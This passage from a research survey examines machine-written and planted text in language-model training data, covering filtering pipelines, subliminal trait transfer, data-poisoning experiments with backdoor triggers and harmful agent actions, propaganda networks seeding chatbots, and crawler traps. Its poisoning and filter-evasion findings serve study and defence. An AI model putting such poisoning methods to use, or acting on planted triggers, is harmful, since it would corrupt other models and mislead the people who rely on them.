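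Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independent starting points, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that a shared starting point is necessary. Newer experiments show that it matters a great deal but is not required. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) fine-tuned students on number sequences from teachers that differed from them in various ways. They counted the students that preferred the animal more strongly than any control student did, and measured how much the probability of the animal's name had risen in those students.

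| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo, a different design | 14% | 2.5 |

Part of the signal was how often each number appeared. When the team replaced the Pythia teachers' sequences with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, 40 to 92 percent of the effect remained, compared with only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo models. The models were small, and the traits were mostly preferences for animals. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after training long enough to damage their general language ability.

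The effect is probably weak for an ordinary crawl, because the text comes from many models and most of them do not share a starting point with the new one. The risk is greater when a company fine-tunes a model on output from another version of that model, and deleting every mention of a trait will not necessarily prevent the model from acquiring it. Knowing which model wrote a text can therefore matter even when every statement in it is true.

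### What happens to the facts

Research on collapse has mostly measured how well models predict text and how varied their output is, not whether that output is true. A model can get worse at predicting Wikipedia articles because it has lost their style, their subjects or their facts, and the average error does not show which. The children's stories in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiment contain few facts that a model could get wrong.

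Sample texts can also mislead. Shumailov and colleagues had successive models continue a passage about English church towers, and a later model drifted off the subject entirely. But the first model, trained on real articles, had already misdated an 18th-century church to the late 19th century. The example is therefore much better evidence that later models became less coherent than that they became less accurate.

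In *SynthSentry*, Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) cite work on "knowledge collapse" in which factual accuracy fell while the text stayed fluent. If this holds more widely, readers would have trouble noticing the decline. The researchers' own small fine-tuning test showed no loss of accuracy from machine text, but they tested only one generation of such text, so the result provides little evidence about repeated training.

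Training on deliberately chosen machine text can raise a model's scores on tests of knowledge. In *Recycling the Web*, adding machine-written rewrites to the training data raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 32.6 to 44.7 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic and professional subjects where guessing gives 25 percent. But the paper does not report how many false statements the rewrites contained, and MMLU is a poor test of obscure knowledge because it covers widely taught subjects.

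Obscure facts are probably the most at risk, even if the old pages that mention them stay online. Suppose the web has a million pages, ten of which give the date of a village bridge, and language models then generate another million pages on popular subjects. A developer who trains on a random sample of fixed size will include, on average, half as many of those ten pages as before.

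## Filtering the training corpus

Developers discard most of a web crawl before training, using filters that test whether a page is readable, well written and different from other pages. There is less agreement on whether they should also filter by origin, date or accuracy, and recent experiments have cast doubt on filtering in general.

### One page through an open pipeline

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, built a training corpus for its Olmo 3 family of language models. The team started with 252.6 billion page captures from 104 Common Crawl snapshots made between 2013 and 2024. Suppose one of the captures is the local historian's article that gives the wrong opening year for a bridge.

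A program called Resiliparse first extracts the text from the page's code. The choice of program matters for some pages, such as those with data tables, where *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) found Resiliparse the most effective of three extractors. The text then goes through a series of tests.

| Step | What it tests | Captures left |
|---|---|---|
| Address blocklist | Banned words in the web address | 99% |
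| Length | Very short or very long text | 59% |
| Characters | Too many symbols, too few letters | 37% |
| Internal repetition | The same lines or phrases repeated on the page | 24% |
| Line clean-up | Boilerplate such as "items in cart" | 21% |
| Language | Whether the text is English | 19% |
| Sentence rules | Heavy capitalization, patterns typical of junk | 15% |
| Exact duplicates | Identical text elsewhere in the crawl | 5.1% |
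| Near-duplicates | Nearly identical text elsewhere | 3.9% |
| Repeated passages | Long strings that recur across pages | 3.8% |
| Quality and topic selection | Resemblance to chosen examples | 1.2% |

The last figure overstates how much content the team lost, because a page that Common Crawl captured in ten snapshots counts ten times at the start. The historian's article should pass easily if it is ordinary English prose of reasonable length. No step checks the date of the bridge or tests whether a machine wrote the page.

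Simple rules of this kind also discard a lot of usable text. In *ReScraper*, Yu, Yan and colleagues (2026) examined common rules on 5,000 pages. A language model judged 31 to 65 percent of the dropped pages to be worth keeping, depending on the rule.

The near-duplicate step shows how little deduplication does about copied claims. It compares runs of five tokens. The similarity *J* of two pages is the number of different runs they share, divided by the number of different runs that appear in either. Comparing every pair among 12.8 billion pages would take far too long, so the team used a method called MinHash, which condenses each page into 286 numbers. Any one of these numbers matches between two pages with probability *J*. The program arranges the numbers in 26 bands of 11 and treats two pages as possible duplicates if every number in at least one band matches. The probability of that is

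1 − (1 − *J*^11)^26.

For two pages with a similarity of 0.8, such as a reprint with a new header, this comes to 90 percent. At 0.5 it is about 1 percent, and a machine paraphrase usually shares far fewer runs than that. If a content farm paraphrased the historian's article two hundred times, nearly all the versions would stay in the corpus, each with the wrong year. The team divided the pages into 32 groups and searched for near-duplicates only within each group, so up to 32 near-copies of one article can remain. The program keeps the most recently crawled copy in each group, which may not be the original.

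Finally, a classifier scores each page's quality. The team sorted the pages into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers per topic, then decided how often to use each tier. In the team's example, the bottom 40 percent of pages are dropped and the top 5 percent appear seven times. If a historian's well-written page gives the wrong year, the model might see that error seven times.

### What quality filters reward

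The team trained the quality classifier using popular Reddit explanations and three collections of instructions and chats as examples of good text, and a sample of filtered web pages as examples of ordinary text. Chatbots wrote much of the chat material. The method follows DCLM, an earlier open project whose classifier also used machine-generated instruction data as good examples, according to *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025). A page that reads like a chatbot's answer may therefore score well because of its style.

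Such classifiers don't keep machine text out, whether or not they prefer it. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, ran a machine-text detector on FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of web pages that a classifier had selected for educational value. The detector's average score was flat until ChatGPT's release and then rose sharply, as did the frequency of phrases such as "rich tapestry". The pages' average educational score hardly changed from year to year, so nobody would have noticed the shift from that score.

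Other filters define quality differently, but their definitions don't include accuracy. In Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues' *TBDFiltering* (2026), a language model rates a sample of pages for educational value, and the filter extends those ratings to pages with similar content. *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses only word frequencies. It calculates the average frequency of a page's words and how much the frequency varies within the page, then discards pages whose values are far from the corpus median.

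This last method favors typical text. When Seo and colleagues added Chinese articles equal to 1 percent of an English corpus, the filter treated nearly all of them as noise, but it accepted them once their share was large enough. The researchers consider this an advantage because a model can't learn a language from a few pages. But as machine text becomes more common, the median would move toward it, and the filter would be more likely to treat unusual human writing as noise.

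Even nonsense can get through filters. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) traced a page of random text, made to trap crawlers, into the released FineWeb corpus, and concludes that developers need to check text for correctness or provenance.

### When the best filter is no filter

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto asked in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (May 2026) whether filtering is necessary at all. They drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from Common Crawl's pre-2023 pages and trained models with 15 million to 7 billion weights. For each dataset, they looked for the best result they could get with any model size and length of training, regardless of how much compute it took.

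On the smallest sample they compared the unfiltered text with five filtered versions:

- English pages only, which kept 28.2 percent of the tokens.
- Pages without excessive repetition, which kept 45.3 percent.
- Pages with at least two common English words such as "the" and "of", which kept 50.4 percent.
- RefinedWeb, a set of rules that includes these three, which kept 13 percent.
- DCLM-Baseline, which adds deduplication and a quality classifier to RefinedWeb, and kept 2.1 percent.

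The test was how well each model predicted text from two filtered web corpora and a collection of machine-written texts. Filtering helped the smallest model, and further training did not seem likely to change that. But models with 330 million weights or more eventually did better when trained on the unfiltered text than on any of the five filtered versions.

Unfiltered text still gave better results when Mohri and colleagues repeated the test with 100 million DCLM-Baseline tokens. The larger test addressed the objection that 2.1 percent of 670 million tokens is only 14 million, too few for any large model. Adding random strings of letters did large models little harm, and adding pages with their words in random order improved the 330-million-weight model after enough training. Shuffled pages still contain some information because related words, such as "France" and "Paris", still appear together.

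The larger the dataset, the longer a model must train before filtering stops helping. For a model with a billion weights, the unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb after about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, three passes through a 2-billion-token sample, and ten through the 10-billion-token sample. Larger models needed fewer passes. Mohri and colleagues extend these trends to DCLM's full pool of 240 trillion tokens and project that unfiltered text would overtake RefinedWeb after about 10^30 arithmetic operations of training.

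The projected 10^30 operations are far beyond current practice. The paper estimates that the largest pretraining runs use near 5 × 10^26, 2,000 times fewer, and cites a forecast of 10^29 by 2030. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so 10^30 operations would be enough for four passes through the pool with a model of about 170 trillion weights. The projection also extends to a pool 24,000 times larger than any in the experiments, and covers RefinedWeb but not the stricter DCLM-Baseline.

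Filtering still helps when the training budget is limited. Busa-Fekete and colleagues trained models with up to 4 billion weights on 172 billion tokens each, and those trained on filtered text did better on average across eight tests than those trained on a random sample. One of their sources held 4.13 trillion tokens, so they could filter heavily and still have enough text.

Yu and colleagues tested the case in between. All their pipelines started from the same 18 million English pages, and each model trained on a fixed number of tokens, so stricter filtering meant repeating the remaining pages more often. The scores are again averages over 22 tests, where random guessing scores 0.

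| Model size (weights) | No rules | C4 rules | FineWeb rules | RefinedWeb rules | ReScraper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 0.133 | 0.137 | 0.147 | 0.126 | 0.153 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.225 | 0.214 | 0.230 | 0.253 | 0.273 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.280 | 0.241 | 0.279 | 0.301 | 0.318 |

At the largest size, using no filtering rules worked better than using C4's and about as well as using FineWeb's, which agrees with Mohri and colleagues. The C4 rules left so little text that the model trained on it 11 times. But RefinedWeb's rules still helped, and so did ReScraper, a small language model that decides page by page whether to keep, edit, delete or rewrite the text. Evidently, careful filtering can still help at a size where crude filtering does harm.

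### False statements are an exception

Mohri and colleagues think some kinds of bad text can do harm. A model can learn to tell random letters from normal prose, but a page that says the capital of France is Copenhagen looks like any other page about France. They expect a model that sees enough such pages to learn the wrong capital.

A small check using exam questions in four subjects suggests that web pages refuting the correct answer are rare. The check searched a web crawl for pages with matching keywords and had GPT-5 mini judge whether each page supported or refuted the correct answer. For college biology, an average of 2.67 pages per question supported the answer and 0.17 refuted it. Supporting pages also outnumbered refuting ones by at least 12 to 1 in astronomy and medical genetics, and the search found no refuting pages for world religions. But these are textbook questions with settled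 answers, and the ratio could be much worse for a dietary supplement or an obscure bridge. The check also relied on one model for all the judgments.

Their crawl ends before 2023 and probably contains little machine-written text. They write that the effect of a larger share is also unclear.

Their appendix includes a simple model of when filtering improves a model's answers. It treats an answer as a weighted vote among similar training examples. If a filter keeps a share *a* of the examples with the right answer and a share *b* of those with a wrong one, then

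odds of the right answer after filtering = odds before × *a*/*b*.

The ratio *a*/*b* is 1 for the clear-writing filter imagined earlier and 4.75 for the fact-checker. Olmo 3's pipeline has no fact-checking step, and building one would be difficult because people can't check billions of pages by hand, and a language model would tend to pass mistakes it shares with the models that made them.

### Dropping or down-weighting flagged pages

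A developer can use the same formula to estimate the benefit of dropping pages that a detector flags. If 330 of 1,000 English pages are machine-written, a filter with the error rates that Visokay and colleagues found for Open Pangram would remove 238 of them, along with 30 human-written pages, assuming that the detector's 72 percent sensitivity holds on the web. Of the 732 pages left, 92, or about one in eight, would still be machine-written.

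Suppose human-written pages are right about some fact 80 percent of the time and machine-written pages 70 percent. These rates are invented because nobody has measured the real ones. Dropping the flagged pages would raise overall accuracy only from 76.7 to 78.7 percent, and 71 percent of the discarded pages would have been right. If both kinds of page were equally accurate, dropping the flagged pages would not improve accuracy.

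The case for dropping flagged pages is stronger when models share a mistake. If every machine-written page gave the same wrong answer to a question, and 80 percent of human-written pages were still right, the filter would raise the share of right answers from 54 to 70 percent. A developer can't know in advance which questions models will get wrong in the same way.

The losses would also be uneven. Open Pangram makes far more mistakes on bilingual pages, and its mistakes cluster by site, so some small publishers could lose nearly all their pages from the corpus while others lost none.

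A developer could instead keep the flagged pages and use them less often, as Olmo 3 does with pages of middling quality. If flagged pages counted for a quarter as much as others, machine text would make up 19 percent of the corpus instead of 33 percent, and writers whose pages were wrongly flagged would keep some influence. There seems to be no published test of lowering a page's weight because a detector flagged it. A developer could also attach a source tag to each page instead of removing the flagged ones.

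Experiments on removing machine-written text are few and small. Myakala and colleagues score batches of text instead of single pages, because errors on individual pages then partly cancel out. They measure how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly rare phrases thin out, and how much three small models' estimates of the text's predictability differ. They combine these measurements into a score for the batch's distance from a sample of older human writing, then remove the highest-scoring batches. In their fine-tuning test, machine text had not lowered accuracy, so there was no damage for removal to repair. The test did show a risk of harm from removing more text than was machine-written.

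*No Model Required* (2026) filters a model's own output between rounds of fine-tuning. Selecting text by its entropy rate, a measure of how unpredictable its characters or words are, preserved variety, while selecting by the model's own probabilities did not. The paper also cites an earlier finding that filtering for grammatical acceptability can make model collapse worse. The results support filtering when a model trains repeatedly on its own output, but they may not apply to a web crawl, which mixes the output of many models with human writing.

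No one appears to have run the experiment that would settle whether removing the flagged pages makes a model more factually accurate. A developer would need to train one model on a recent crawl, a second on the same crawl without the flagged pages, and a third on the crawl with the same number of pages removed at random, then compare their accuracy. The third model would show how much of any difference came from having less text.

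### Keeping only older pages

A date cut-off avoids the detector's errors. A Common Crawl snapshot from October 2022 cannot contain anything a chatbot wrote in 2024, however human it sounds.

The most obvious loss is recent knowledge, such as the European watermarking rules that took effect in August 2026. A model trained only on such snapshots would also be worse at predicting newer text in general. Thomas and colleagues trained a separate model with 411 million weights on each year's pages in three corpora and tested it on every other year. The models did worse the further the test year was from the training year, and worse on later years than on earlier ones. A developer who sets a cut-off faces the harder case, because people will use the model on text written after it.

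A cut-off also excludes some old human writing. It would remove a 2015 article that Common Crawl first captured in 2024, unless other evidence showed the article's age. Pew Research Center found that few pages carry a publication date in their code. Publishers can also enter any date they like.

Developers don't seem to be doing this. Olmo 3 uses crawls up to the end of 2024, and *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) uses crawls made after a model's original cut-off to update its knowledge. Developers could compromise by keeping the whole older archive and adding recent pages only from publishers with a known record. This would keep most major news but exclude recent work by unknown writers.

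### Limiting copies, rewriting and licensing

Since copying distorts the evidence more than machine origin does, a developer might limit how many pages can repeat one claim. Existing tools limit only repeated wording, and even that can make models worse, as it did when FineWeb's developers removed duplicates across all their web snapshots. The remaining text had more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords than the removed text. Good pages may stay online longer and so appear in more snapshots. Olmo 3's team also regards a high duplicate count as a weak sign of quality, but discards the count and later repeats the pages that its classifier rates highly.

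Limiting the number of pages per claim would be harder. A program would have to extract the claims from each page, as Google's Knowledge-Based Trust did with many errors, and a strict limit would discard independent confirmation along with copies. If 95 independent pages gave the right year for the bridge and 5 gave the wrong one, a limit of five pages per claim would keep five pages for each year. A better rule would limit only pages that share an origin, but most pages lack the provenance needed to apply it. No open pipeline seems to have tried either rule.

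Rewriting can recover useful text that a filter would otherwise delete. Most of ReScraper's operations only remove lines or phrases, so the remaining words are the author's own. It rewrites a page only when the page seems too badly written to repair but still has some educational content. Yu and colleagues trained it on examples from a rewriting model that had learned to stay faithful to its source. But rewriting turns a person's page into machine text, can introduce new mistakes, and loses whatever the original wording revealed about its author. A faithful rewrite also keeps the source's errors, such as the wrong year in the historian's article.

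Licensing known sources gives the clearest provenance. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) collects 8 terabytes of openly licensed text from 30 sources, including research papers, books and encyclopedias. That is about a fifth of the 36.5 terabytes in Olmo 3's web pool after deduplication. A corpus like this would contain much less writing from forums, small-business sites and personal pages. A license is also no evidence that a text is accurate, but a developer can check a sample from each of 30 sources, which is impossible for millions of websites.

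### What developers disclose

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese open-weight model, states that its developers remove "batched auto-generated and templated content" from web data to reduce the risk of model collapse. The filter seems to target mass-produced pages more than all machine-written text. The report does not explain how the filter works, give the share of pages removed or compare the model with one trained on unfiltered data.

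Olmo 3's documentation is far more detailed, and shows that its developers chose to train on machine text. After pretraining the model on 5.9 trillion tokens, they trained it on another 100 billion chosen to improve particular skills. About 58 percent of those tokens came from sources they label synthetic, such as worked mathematics problems and question-and-answer pairs. They tested many of these sources one at a time in short training runs and kept those that raised scores, but they did not test the machine text in the web crawl this way.

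Comparable counts for the corpora behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini don't seem to be public, so outsiders can't tell how much machine-written web text those models were trained on, or whether their developers tried to remove it.

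## Text planted to mislead models

Most of the errors discussed so far are accidents, such as a historian's mistyped date or a detail that a model made up. But some people publish text because they want models to learn or repeat it. A source's past accuracy is then a weaker guide to its next claim, since a publisher can earn trust with accurate claims and then use it to spread a lie.

### When a good record stops predicting

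Suppose a local news site reports hundreds of football results and gets 99.8 percent of them right. Shortly before an election, it reports that a candidate for mayor has a criminal conviction. If the owner is honest and checks court records as carefully as scores, the story has a likelihood ratio of 499 (0.998/0.002). If the owner built the site to smear the candidate, the site would run the story whether or not it was true, so the ratio is 1.

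A reader usually can't tell which kind of site this is. Suppose 5 percent of sites with such a record are the second kind. The probability of seeing the story is 0.95 × 0.998 + 0.05 = 0.998 if the conviction is real, and 0.95 × 0.002 + 0.05 = 0.052 if it is not, so the ratio falls to about 19. More football results would barely raise it, because even if the honest sites never made a mistake, the ratio could not exceed 1/0.05, or 20.

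A long record of accuracy doesn't guarantee that a publisher is honest, because dishonest publishers can build one too. A publisher can use a language model to turn a public feed of sports scores into match reports at almost no cost. A truth-discovery algorithm that gives each site a single accuracy score would then also trust that site's claims about criminal convictions. A record is more informative when it covers claims that the publisher had a reason to misreport.

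There is little published evidence of anyone building a record of reliability in order to exploit it, which takes more work than making a site look reliable. The closest example comes from the think tank Demos, which, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), describes people placing false material on credible-looking sites so that chatbots will treat it as reliable when they search.

### A few hundred documents

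Data poisoning means placing text where developers will use it for training, to change a model's behavior or beliefs. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities reported how much text this takes in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into each training set. The documents taught the models to write gibberish after a certain trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

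The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 percent of the training data for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 percent for a 13-billion-parameter one. The number of planted examples also mattered more than their share of the data when the team trained a model to switch from English to German, and when they planted examples during fine-tuning. In the fine-tuning tests, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

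Earlier research had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed share of the corpus, such as 0.1 percent. For the largest models in this study, that would be about 155,000 documents of the same length, and for the 5.9 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's pretraining it would be 3.5 million. If a fixed number of documents is enough, developers can't protect a model by adding clean text, and a bigger crawl gives an attacker more places to publish. Spot checks are also unlikely to catch the attack, because a random sample of 10,000 pages from a billion would have about a 0.25 percent chance of including even one of 250 planted pages.

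Nobody has confirmed that the number of planted documents needed stays constant for models as large as today's, and follow-up studies show that the number depends on the behavior and the training method. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a harder behavior, in which an AI agent takes a harmful action when a trigger appears. They also put the models through the usual later stages of training on clean data, which Souly and colleagues had not done. In a single run of a model with 4 billion weights, 2,500 planted documents led to the action on only 1.4 percent of test prompts, even with 32 tries per prompt. Two hundred times as many documents raised that to 20 percent. Larger models were more susceptible, even though every size trained on the same amount of planted text.

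In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, the minimum number of planted examples needed to affect a model seemed to depend on the batch size, which is the number of examples the model processes before each update to its weights. In one setup, 500 planted examples among 100,000 clean ones were enough, but 400 were not. Adding clean examples sometimes strengthened the effect, and one model learned nothing from 15,000 planted examples until the researchers mixed in clean ones. According to *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), a model's sensitivity to planted examples also changes during training.

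### False beliefs are a different test

None of this shows that 250 documents can make a model believe something false. The clean text did not contradict the planted documents, because ordinary web pages don't cover what should follow an unusual trigger phrase. But thousands of pages give the correct date of a famous battle, and they would contradict a false one. Planted text is probably more likely to mislead a model about an obscure fact. If only ten pages correctly date a village bridge, 250 planted pages would far outnumber them.

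*Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on synthetic documents that asserted false claims. The models typically began to accept a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and less plausible claims needed more. That is 8 to 40 times the number in the gibberish experiment, though the comparison is loose because the training methods differed.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) tested planted opinions, such as a preference for one car maker over another. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, planted text making up 0.001 percent of the training tokens raised the share of test pairs on which the model favored the promoted company from 52.5 to 63.7 percent. In the smallest model, with 65 million weights, the same share of planted text added only 3 points. The larger model was trained on 20 times as much text, which included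 20 times as much planted text. This is consistent with the idea that the amount of planted text matters more than its share.

Most of the effect disappeared after instruction tuning, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The 1.3-billion-parameter model kept an advantage of 2 or 3 points, which could easily be chance because each score comes from 60 test pairs. A planted preference may fade in a finished chatbot, at least at these sizes.

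Larger volumes of propaganda do seem to affect models. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Nature* that state-controlled media in training data influences how models talk about politics. A member of the team later found that newer models complete phrases from state-coordinated media substantially more often than the models in the original study. This is evidence of memorization, but a model can memorize a slogan without generating text that supports it.

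### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to influence chatbots is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the network writes nothing original and republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 daily visitors for one of the sites, which suggests that human readers are not the main audience.

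Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, put the network's output at 3.6 million articles in 2024. Their employer, NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories the network had spread and reported that the chatbots repeated them 33 percent of the time.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disputed both the figure and the explanation in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a reply in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. They objected that NewsGuard had not published its full set of prompts and had included in its figure some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. They put 13 prompts to four chatbots repeatedly from two countries and collected 416 answers. Only 21 supported a false claim, and 34 cited a Pravda site, usually with a warning that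 the claim was unverified or disputed.

All 34 citations came from narrow prompts about details that the mainstream press had not covered. The researchers therefore blame data voids, subjects with few reliable sources, more than successful manipulation of the models. Their comparison is small, since only three of the 13 prompts concerned widely debunked claims.

The two explanations are also compatible. A propagandist can choose a subject that nobody else covers, or create one by inventing an event. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by GDI, an organization that studies disinformation, gives the example of a Ukrainian village that Russia falsely claimed to have captured. Mainstream news outlets had no reason to report that nothing had happened there.

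Later audits asked different questions and counted different things:

| Study | Questions | What it counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | False stories from the Pravda network | Repeated the story | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Known Kremlin claims, mostly narrow | Supported the claim | 5% |
| Demos, reported by InternetUA, July 2026 | Claims by one sanctioned Russian outlet | Supported or reinforced the claim | About 17% |
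| GDI, October 2026 | Contested or false claims with little mainstream coverage | Repeated the claim, with or without a caveat | 70–71% |

GDI chose questions likely to cause trouble, and its total includes answers that attributed the claim to a source or cast doubt on it. Claude Sonnet 5 presented the claim as true in about 20 percent of its answers, and Mistral Large in about 34 percent.

The largest audit is also the most reassuring. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes a system that generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news about Ukraine, put them to five models, and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10 percent of answers to questions about propaganda themes agreed with Kremlin narratives, and the rate was even lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine.

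Data voids only partly explain why AI assistants cite sources that hostile states own or influence. In *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) analyzed 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants during Latvia's 2026 election. The assistants cited such sources in 34.6 percent of Russian-language answers, compared with 9.8 percent in English and 4.0 percent in Latvian. The Pravda network accounted for only 1 percent of those citations. Most were to openly Russian state media and institutions, and they appeared most often on well-documented topics.

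One possible reason is that leading newspapers in democracies often use paywalls or block AI crawlers, while state media is free to read, as FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) points out. The Latvian answers were generally factual, but the assistants rarely told readers that a source was state-affiliated. Such an outlet can be accurate on routine news and still be unreliable about its government's war.

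A citation shows that a chatbot retrieved a page, so these audits reveal little about whether the Pravda network has changed any model's weights.

### Traps for crawlers

Some website owners feed junk to AI crawlers because they object to companies training on their pages. A crawler trap, or tarpit, wastes a crawler's time by serving it an endless maze of generated pages. Other tools serve fluent text and code with deliberate errors. *Anti-AI in the Wild*, published in November 2026, traced the output of both kinds of tool into public archives.

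Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three sources of planted text between January and June 2026. Of these, 495 came from one maze, 55 from a blogger's homemade trap and 14 from a service that supplies deliberate errors. The tools' developers ran all three, so the count doesn't show how much planted text comes from other websites that use the tools.

The researchers then ran the archived pages through their reproduction of FineWeb's filters, which kept 3.0 percent of the maze pages. To check this against the real corpus, they searched two FineWeb crawls from 2025, containing more than 443 million documents. Common Crawl had captured 36 maze pages in those two crawls, so at a 3.0 percent survival rate, about one should appear in FineWeb. The researchers found one, the page of random text mentioned earlier.

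A single page of nonsense among 443 million is unlikely to affect a model, especially since large models seem to tolerate random text. The service that plants errors is more worrying. Human reviewers found made-up facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5 percent of its code samples. Yet 93.6 percent of its code passed a public filtering pipeline, compared with 95.0 percent of ordinary code from GitHub. The filters removed much of the service's text, but mostly because of its format, and the rule responsible removed genuine technical documentation even more often.

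This is why the researchers call for checking whether text is correct or where it came from, which filters for surface quality do not do. They did not train any models on the junk, so its effect on a model's answers is unknown.

### Which defenses address which problem

Defenses based on a text's origin include lists of banned sites and lower weights for pages where strangers can post. Graf and colleagues suggest treating reader comments separately from the main text, since most filters judge a page as a whole. They estimate that 0.13 percent of Common Crawl pages could carry a planted comment into a corpus built with Olmo 3's filters. That is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in that corpus.

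Banning a source may not keep its claims out of a model's answers. When GDI blocked 191 sites from Claude's search results, the number of answers that drew on them fell from 30 of 34 to 1. The number that agreed with the false or contested claim did not clearly change, perhaps because other sites repeated it. A complete ban would also remove accurate reports of what a government has said.

Limiting volume, for example by removing duplicates, works against flooding. The blogger's trap served the same few pages under many addresses, so deduplication cut 179 captures to 55 documents. Such limits would do little against a few hundred differently worded pages, which may be enough for a simple poisoning attack.

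Checks on independence suit the Pravda network better, because its sites mostly repeat other people's material. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* describes them as "seemingly independent websites", and a system that traced their articles to the original sources could count 150 sites as one source or none. It could also treat a lack of reports from other sources as evidence. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a village has fallen, and the attacking army would announce its capture whether or not it had. If independent monitors would report a real capture 70 percent of the time and a false one 2 percent of the time, the absence of a report from them multiplies the odds by 0.3/0.98 and lowers the probability to about 7 percent.

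Claude did part of this in GDI's test. It said that every report it had found about the village's capture came from Russian state media citing the defense ministry, and that it could not find independent confirmation. Mistral's model, asked the same question eight times, sometimes denied the capture and sometimes stated it as fact.

Checking the content is the most direct defense, but it is hard to automate. In the crawler-trap study, six language models agreed poorly to moderately with human reviewers about which samples contained errors (0.16 to 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), while the reviewers agreed closely with each other (0.92). Having a model rewrite web pages before training removes planted gibberish, but Graf and colleagues found that about two-thirds of planted false claims survived. Software can test whether code runs correctly, but a fact-checker has little to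 check a claim against when only one side has reported it.

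## Teaching a model which sources are reliable

Developers who can't check every page could keep doubtful pages in the corpus and show the model where each one came from. Putting its web address in front of each page seems to make training more efficient, and small experiments suggest that a model can learn to absorb more from a source that has usually been right. But written warnings that a document is false have done surprisingly little to stop models from learning its claims as fact.

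### An address before every page

Researchers call the use of such source tags metadata conditioning. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, presented a version called MeCo in January 2025. For the first 90 percent of training, each page follows a line with its site's name, such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org". Ordinary training adjusts the weights to raise

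sum of log P(token | earlier tokens),

while MeCo raises

sum of log P(token | site name, earlier tokens).

The model is given the site name as input, but both sums cover only the tokens of the page itself, because training the model to predict the name as well slightly lowered later test results. The last 10 percent of training leaves out the names so that the model also works on text without them. A model trained with a site name on every page until the end averaged 50.3 percent on ten tests of knowledge and common sense that came without site names, compared with 55.7 percent after ordinary training.

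A MeCo model with 1.6 billion weights, trained with the untagged final stage, averaged 56.7 percent after 160 billion tokens. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score, so MeCo used a third less data. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once, but they saw gains at four model sizes, up to 8 billion weights, and with three different web corpora.

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, found an even larger saving. They put the full web address before 90 percent of documents and left the other 10 percent untagged throughout training. Their model needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. But the advantage appeared only when the test prompt included five worked examples. With those examples, the tagged model scored 47.8 percent and the ordinary one 46.7. Without them, the scores were 46.9 and 46.7. The team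 also trained a model by the MeCo recipe and found no gain, perhaps because they used different data and testing software.

An experiment with an artificial language may explain the role of the worked examples. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) generated strings of symbols from 32 grammars, each defined by five yes-or-no choices. Half of the training strings carried a tag, which could reveal none, some or all of those choices. The researchers then gave each model the start of a string, without a tag, and counted how often the model completed it grammatically.

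| Choices revealed by the tag in training | 5-symbol prompt | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| Three of five | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| All five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

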